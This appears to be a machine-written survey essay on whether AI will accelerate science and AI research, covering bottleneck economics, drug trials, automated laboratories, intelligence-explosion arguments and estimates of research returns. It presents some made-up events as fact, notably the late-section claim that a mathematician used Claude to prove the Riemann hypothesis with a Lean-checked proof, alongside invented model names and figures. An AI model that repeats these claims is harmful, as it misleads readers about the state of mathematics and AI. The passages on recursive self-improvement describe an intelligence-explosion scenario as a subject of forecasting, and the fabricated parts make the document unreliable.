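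Our baker's search for the best loaf is an example of substitution. When she changed one setting at a time, she baked 12 loaves one after another, and their rising times added up to 800 minutes. If robots gave her 400 ovens and did all the mixing and tasting, she could try every combination at once. She would still have to let the loaves rise before they could be tasted, which would take 200 minutes, the longest time on her list. She would use 33 times as many loaves to get the answer in a quarter of the time, and she would no longer risk settling on a loaf that wasn't the best.

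### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2019 model, has since tried to put real figures on it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy with σ set at 0.3. They call its tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output however plentiful the others become.

With σ at 0.3, even extreme automation has modest effects. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti take the work a person can do remotely at a computer to be a third of the economy. Infinitely productive machines for all of that work would raise output by 18 per cent (their formula gives nearer 19). The result is very sensitive to σ. Automating the same work raises output by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

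The 18 per cent figure also depends on the displaced workers staying idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, the gain could be as high as 78 per cent. That is more than four times as large, though still finite even with infinite productivity on the automated tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also find that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to count the tasks that machines took over each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of 3.6 points falls to 0.1.

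Their projections also depend on a single assumption about how fast machines will improve. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, income per person will be 13 per cent above its previous trend by 2060. An earlier draft put the gain at 19 per cent after 40 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster projection starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

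In the slower projection, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent to people for ever. Knowing whether the last tasks will ever be automated, though very important in theory, would therefore help little in predicting the next few decades unless automation speeds up a lot.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects automation to bring very large gains eventually, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall progress. He argues that the gains will be delayed because people must still decide which hypothesis to test. One critic, Bayesian Investor (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider, and so predicts in *weak links and limits to economic growth* that growth will be at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. In *Why Economists and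 AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers comes down to how seriously each side takes weak links.

### Four stages of research

In *AI in Science*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) try to fit two opposing views into one model. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 per cent over ten years. Jones, before his work on weak links, had considered what would follow if AI raised growth to perhaps 10 per cent a year. Much of the gap arises because Jones was thinking about machines that produce ideas, while Acemoglu looked at machines replacing labour in existing work. Acemoglu left out changes to science itself because he doubted that large ones would come within ten years.

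In their chapter, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They give each stage a productivity figure and multiply the four to get overall productivity. One very weak stage therefore keeps the total low, as Acemoglu would expect, but a tenfold gain at any one stage raises the total tenfold. This makes the potential gains from AI much larger than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

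Whether the generosity is justified depends on what the AI improves. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year, and one in 100 works. If AI proposes ten times as many compounds of the same quality, the laboratory still tests only 100 and finds one that works. If AI proposes compounds that are five times as likely to work, the laboratory finds five. Agrawal and colleagues measure the design stage by how productive each test is, so their formula describes AI that chooses better compounds, and would overstate the benefit of AI that only proposes more of them.

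They also assume that research will still need human judgment somewhere for about the next ten years, particularly where data are scarce. This assumption lets their model accommodate Acemoglu's view, but they offer no measurement of it. The Epoch AI tests, in which models missed key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people, give it some support. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against it, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer.

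### Fifty-two weeks of dosing

Drug development has the best-documented bottleneck in science. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company used one AI system to choose the protein the drug targets and another to design the molecule. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says nobody had previously linked that protein to fibrosis. So AI contributed to the idea as well as the design.

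Testing has moved at the usual speed. In a 12-week trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity. The final trial will give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, and Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial "under favorable conditions".

Automation could shorten parts of this last stage. But even if AI made recruitment, analysis and regulatory review instant, the 52 weeks of dosing would remain, so the stage could go at most three or four times as fast. Dosing is hard to shorten because the trial has to show whether the benefit lasts.

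Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is about ten times the normal pace. Faster trials alone would not produce that speedup. Companies could also run many more trials at once, if they found the patients and the money, or AI could make each trial more likely to succeed. If one drug in ten passes its trials today and better predictions raised that to three in ten, patients would get three times as many new drugs even if each trial took as long as it does now.

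Automating one task can speed up a science much less than it speeds up that task. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, calling it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Biology as a whole advanced far less than that, because working out a protein's shape is only one of the tasks that lead to a treatment.

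### Three times the papers

If AI has already sped up science, published papers might show it. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent.

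Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders about 1.4 years earlier. AI may not be the cause, since ambitious or well-funded scientists could be both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools. But Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists at similar points early in their careers, which makes it less likely that ambition and funding explain the whole difference.

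Meanwhile, the range of topics narrowed. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less in follow-up research. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. Bottleneck models would also predict this shift, since the slow task of collecting data is already finished in those subjects.

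The 4.63 per cent figure shows that AI papers cluster more tightly than other papers, but it does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it would without AI. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the clustered papers may add to the research that would have been done anyway. Most of the methods in the study are older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the results provide little evidence about AI agents.

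More recent data also show no clear sign of faster science. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, counted papers on a public preprint server up to June 2026. Papers per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. If two people who used to write one paper each start putting both names on both papers, each appears to have doubled their output, though together they still write two papers. Individual papers contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before. Brand's count ended before the October wave of proofs, and paper counts are a weak measure of discovery.

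### Whether AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that extra output from automated tasks can do harm, whereas in the bottleneck models it is useless at worst. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by most measures stayed constant or slowed, which they call the production-progress paradox. They say AI companies and funders are adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

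Readers' attention is one of the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Suppose the scientists in a field can read 1,000 papers a year, and 1,000 appear, of which 50 are important. AI then triples the number of papers to 3,000, of which 90 are important. If readers can't tell in advance which papers matter, they will read about 30 of the important ones instead of 50, so the field learns less even though more important work exists. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that a flood of papers makes scientists fall back on work that is already famous, so new ideas have more trouble getting noticed.

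Errors can also slow science. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of machine learning had led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and that a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no tool that was useful in the clinic. Even accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles to their model, and it predicted the planets' positions well. Similarly, a neural network trained on 10 million orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

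They also worry that people will stop understanding their fields, and there is a precedent that did not involve AI. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject. Few people stayed to work on the interesting questions that remained, and Thurston thought neighbouring areas suffered too.

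A commenter on the essay objected that it concerns AI like the models of July 2025, whereas the leaders who promise faster science mean much more capable systems. This is a fair reply to the argument about errors, whose evidence comes mostly from older machine learning. Formal proof checking has since removed much of the worry about errors in mathematics, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that AI could help find mistakes.

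The objection is weaker against the arguments about attention and understanding, because a more capable AI would produce even more for people to read. But an AI that sorted papers well could show our 1,000-paper readers all 90 of the important ones, so whether AI slows science may depend on whether its ability to judge work improves as fast as its ability to produce it. Thurston's case also suggests that the damage comes partly from how universities give credit, which they could change.

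### Laboratories that run themselves

Where experiments are the bottleneck, the most direct solution is to automate them too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, rather than in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

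The cost fell by 40 per cent, from the best published result of $698 per gram to $422. Smith, Wong and colleagues make clear in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the model had help. Halfway through, the team switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and the results improved sharply. People also prepared and loaded the chemicals, and fixed solutions that the robots had trouble dispensing. Nobody ran the same six rounds with an ordinary statistical optimiser, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

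Each mixture takes about 20 hours to react, so six rounds need only about five days of waiting if robots run the mixtures in each round side by side. The project took six months because most of the time went on other work, including finding new ingredients and fixing equipment problems. Better automation could save much of that time.

Other laboratories have made similar but smaller gains. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports on a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designs and carries out DNA experiments from a single typed request. People only restock it and service the machines. It matched the yields that experts had achieved in making DNA, and it ran several procedures at once 3.2 times as fast. That is far less than one might expect from removing people almost entirely, which suggests that the machines and the chemistry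 now limit the speed. Machines also break down, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that work around the clock on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies, and asks whether scientists can trust them to get it right.

How much such laboratories can speed up science depends largely on how long each physical test takes. The PoLARIS laboratory, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, made light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, each guided by the results so far. The table compares it with the other two cases and shows how many rounds would fit into a year if everything except the test itself took no time.

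| Test | Time for one test | Rounds possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a new crystal | 6 minutes | about 88,000 |
| Yield of a protein mixture | 20 hours | about 440 |
| Effect of rentosertib on patients | 52 weeks | 1 |

Robots could therefore transform research on crystals and greatly speed up work on protein mixtures. They can do little for the research in the last row except let more trials run in parallel. Research on software, including AI, is closer to the top of the table because a computer can run most of the tests.

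Simulation can replace a slow test with a calculation. AlphaFold did this for protein shapes, which researchers previously had to work out by experiment, one protein at a time. Clancy's model leaves out this kind of substitution. But AlphaFold was trained on a large collection of shapes that experimenters had already determined, and no comparable collection records what thousands of drugs do inside thousands of patients. Until someone builds one, or finds a way to do without it, a simulated patient can help a company decide which drug to test, but the company will still have to run the trial.

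## Whether AI research could speed itself up

A better AI system can do more of the research that leads to its successor, whereas a better crystal does not help anyone plan the next experiment on crystals. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*). Those machines would design better ones in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind.

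The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore restated Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about returns, asking how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Nuclear chain reactions depend on a similar quantity. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The reaction dies out if, on average, fewer than one of them splits another atom, and grows if more than one does.

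Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns includes human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only when the benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so he infers that the returns on a larger brain were rising, presumably as its "software" improved too. This is evidence about the value of bigger brains, but it is weak evidence about the returns on research, because our ancestors did not design their successors.

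### Steady progress from ever more scientists

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science is already a self-improving system, because scientists invent tools that help them do more science. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers improve exponentially, yet Chollet thinks science advances at a steady pace. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He blames this on friction, such as the growing amount each researcher has to learn and the difficulty of coordinating a system with more parts. He expects similar friction to hold back self-improving AI.

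In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has advanced steadily, but attributed this to human limits that an AI might not share. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas a computer can copy what another computer has learned. People also combine their efforts badly. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. If thousands of minds together can do worse than one slightly better mind, adding many more scientists may help little, while a better scientist could help a lot.

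Both sides have weak evidence. Chollet's comparison of two halves of a century in physics is a matter of judgment, and Yudkowsky's claim that human institutions are mostly to blame is an assertion. Yudkowsky also cites a Go program that surpassed all human players after three days of playing itself, but Go has rules that determine who won. Still, he is right that a steady pace under human researchers does not determine the pace under other kinds of researcher.

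The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He relies on the kind of evidence Bloom and colleagues collected, which shows that each improvement in a technology tends to take more research than the one before. If AI follows this pattern, its growth will slow unless research effort keeps rising, and Thorstad thinks people who predict an explosion have not given a good enough reason to expect otherwise.

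Some argue that better AI would itself supply the extra research effort needed as ideas get harder to find. Whether AI research could speed itself up would then depend on whether the supply of automated researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists express this balance with a number called r, which is how many times AI efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. If AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of efficiency would double the number of automated researchers.

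Here is how the calculation goes when r is 1.25:

1. One doubling of efficiency needs total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74. Each doubling therefore takes 1.74 times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, twice as many automated researchers are available.
3. The next doubling takes 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long.

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.8) = 2.38 times as much work as the last, so it takes 2.38/2 = 1.19 times as long. The table shows the effect of this slowdown if the first doubling takes six months.

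| r | Work needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, so progress is rapid even in the slowest row, but it speeds up only if r is above 1.

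The same calculation, applied to other technologies, shows why either result is possible when ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of transistor density took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the next would have taken 1.14/2 = 0.57 times as long, which corresponds to an r of about 5. For corn, research effort rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009 while yields did not quite double, so r was below a half. Research productivity fell in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence can't show whether AI is more like chips or more like corn.

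### Estimates of r

Several researchers have tried to measure r for AI itself, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their results. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, and Davidson and Houlden studied image recognition. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers image recognition and language models.

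| What people were improving | Year of estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition (Davidson and Houlden) | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

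Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below it.

Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates (0.92/0.86). The weak point is the efficiency figure, which pools four estimates. The highest would give an r of 1.36 and the lowest about 0.1. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular innovations and counted only the gains that did not depend on making the models bigger.

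In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast such an explosion would be. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that once AI did all the research, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months if no other bottleneck appeared.

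The figures Chan and colleagues use in that calculation are generous. They imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although people working in parallel usually duplicate some of one another's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The conclusion would still hold, but it would fail if r were below 1.

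Chan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of r could also be too high or too low. Most of the data come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, so some gains credited to better ideas may have come from the added computing power, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools, which could make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, concluded that the data behind the whole debate are shakier than most people realise.

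### More researchers or better ones

Measuring AI progress with a single number also hides the difference between having more automated researchers and having better ones. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore requires both that the cost of running AI fall fast enough and that the share of research tasks AI can do grow fast enough. People would still limit the pace if agents got cheaper but could never choose which experiments to run. Even if agents learned to do every task, a fixed number of computers could run only a fixed number of them unless they also got cheaper.

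Tadepalli measures the growth in AI's abilities by the length of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time, as recorded by METR. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. At that rate AI easily meets the condition on tasks. The condition on running costs is a close call, because it depends on the r of 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, AI met both conditions in 49 per cent of cases. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the model leaves out computing power for experiments.

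The estimate for tasks is probably less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that whether AI can do a piece of research depends only on how long it would take a person. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves its models. Differences in how long the tasks take may explain some of that gap, but the kind of work surely matters too.

### Computing power for experiments

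AI research needs computers to test ideas as well as people or agents to think of them. If the tests take most of the time and money, a million automated researchers could spend most of their day waiting for results.

Better algorithms do not automatically solve this problem. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten test runs a month at close to the size of its best model, and its agents then find a method that gets the same result with half the computing power. The company could now run twenty tests a month at the old quality. But it will use the new method to train a stronger model on all its computers, and testing ideas for that model will take bigger runs, so it will again have room for only ten a month.

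Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research workers and computing power can substitute for each other, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper compared with wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58, which means that enough extra research labor could make up for a shortage of computing power.

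Whitfill and Wu then counted test runs at close to full size instead of raw computing power. Because the biggest models grew quickly, the cost of each such run rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. If σ is zero, extra thinkers add nothing without extra test runs, and an explosion could happen only if new ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

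Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research. They assumed that each company's research always used a third as much as its training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption most weakens the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of full-size tests never changed.

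There is other evidence that the size of experiments matters. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as models get bigger. The transformer, for instance, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so researchers who could run only small tests might have overlooked it. People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that a large automated workforce could get better at this and might also choose its experiments more carefully.

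OpenAI's researchers have given a rough indication of how they currently value labour and computing power. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. When asked separately about staff, they gave a median answer of 40 per cent of the team. If computing power were the only constraint on their work, giving up 30 per cent of it would not be worthwhile. But the trade was hypothetical, and a company with thousands of times as much automated labour and the same computers might value the two very differently. In its September report, OpenAI expected computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrank.

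Training a new model also takes time, currently three months or more for the longest runs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this delay has been neglected, and that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. With an r of 1.25 and a first doubling of six months, the sixth doubling would take three months, and any later one would have to take less time than a company now needs to train a large model from scratch. Companies can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much progress they can make that way.

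### Picking apples

The models behind r assume that more automated research always buys more progress, though at a falling rate. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that this is wrong for AI agents that are weaker than the best people. In their picture, the possible improvements to a piece of software are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. Agents pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the share of apples left on the tree is

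share left = λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of the apples that agents can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The part before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the rest covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the improvements. A week of agent work finds 90 per cent of the remaining improvements that agents can reach, while a week of human work costing the same finds 20 per cent of all remaining improvements. The table shows the share of improvements not yet found.

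| Weeks of spending | Agents only | People only | Agents for one week, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 80.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 51.2% | 29.4% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 18.8% |

Agents that run for two weeks instead of one make most of the remaining easy gains, but they never make the other 40 per cent, however long they run. People overtake them in the fifth week. The best plan is to run the agents first and then go back to human work.

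This leads to a different forecast from the one based on r. Each new generation of agents would bring a quick jump in progress, which would then return to roughly the human pace until a model could reach higher. If the next model could reach 80 per cent of the apples, it would clear half of what the last one left. Progress would sustain itself only if the apples each generation picked made the next one tall enough to reach many more. If progress is measured by the length of tasks that agents can do, each doubling would have to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

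Some of Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who let an agent work on his program for training a small language model. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. Most were adjustments to settings, the kind of small innovation that Hanson thinks makes up most progress.

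A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one of the series that METR followed, lets us compare agents with people. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two records by AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, by replacing slow loops with library functions and by combining two operations. This contrast fits the apple tree analogy, but an AI system made a much larger cut to the image-training record.

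The repeated attempts at Erdős's problems also fit this picture, since running GPT-6 Astra again mostly solved the same ones. But the best models quickly became able to solve harder problems. When Cunningham and Shetty wrote in the spring of 2026, mathematicians were describing AI as good at clearing the easiest problems. By late November, Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean had accepted the proof, as Defector reported. If new generations arrive every few months and each can solve much harder problems than the last, the jumps in ability will look like steady acceleration.

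Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out a reason for progress to continue between generations. The tree in their model has a fixed number of apples, a simplification they acknowledge, but in real research one discovery often makes others possible. For example, a new training method like Muon has settings that nobody had reason to tune before it existed, and agents are good at tuning settings.

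### What agents do inside AI companies

AI companies now report how much of their own research AI does. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

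The calculation used for the 100-week project also applies to these figures. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). At 23 per cent, it would go 1.3 times as fast. The real effect on OpenAI's research could be smaller, because people have to find and fix the agents' failures, or larger, if researchers rearrange their work to rely less on the tasks that agents do badly.

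Some of the rise may not be due to better agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The success rate could also fall if researchers come to trust the agents and give them harder tasks.

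Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, how they planned experiments, and work that looked finished but contained mistakes. These complaints resemble what Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own research.

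An increase in the number of completed tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI, and no company has published a figure for how much that progress has sped up. In a note on a paper about the economics of self-improving AI, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. The note lists several things that could make an acceleration die out, including shortages of data and computing power, and agents whose skills are useful only for particular algorithms. METR does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to sustain an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

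Some of the best evidence on how near that point is comes from researchers' accounts of who had the ideas. The OpenAI researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said people had come up with every central idea and AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea is hard to assign even between two human colleagues.
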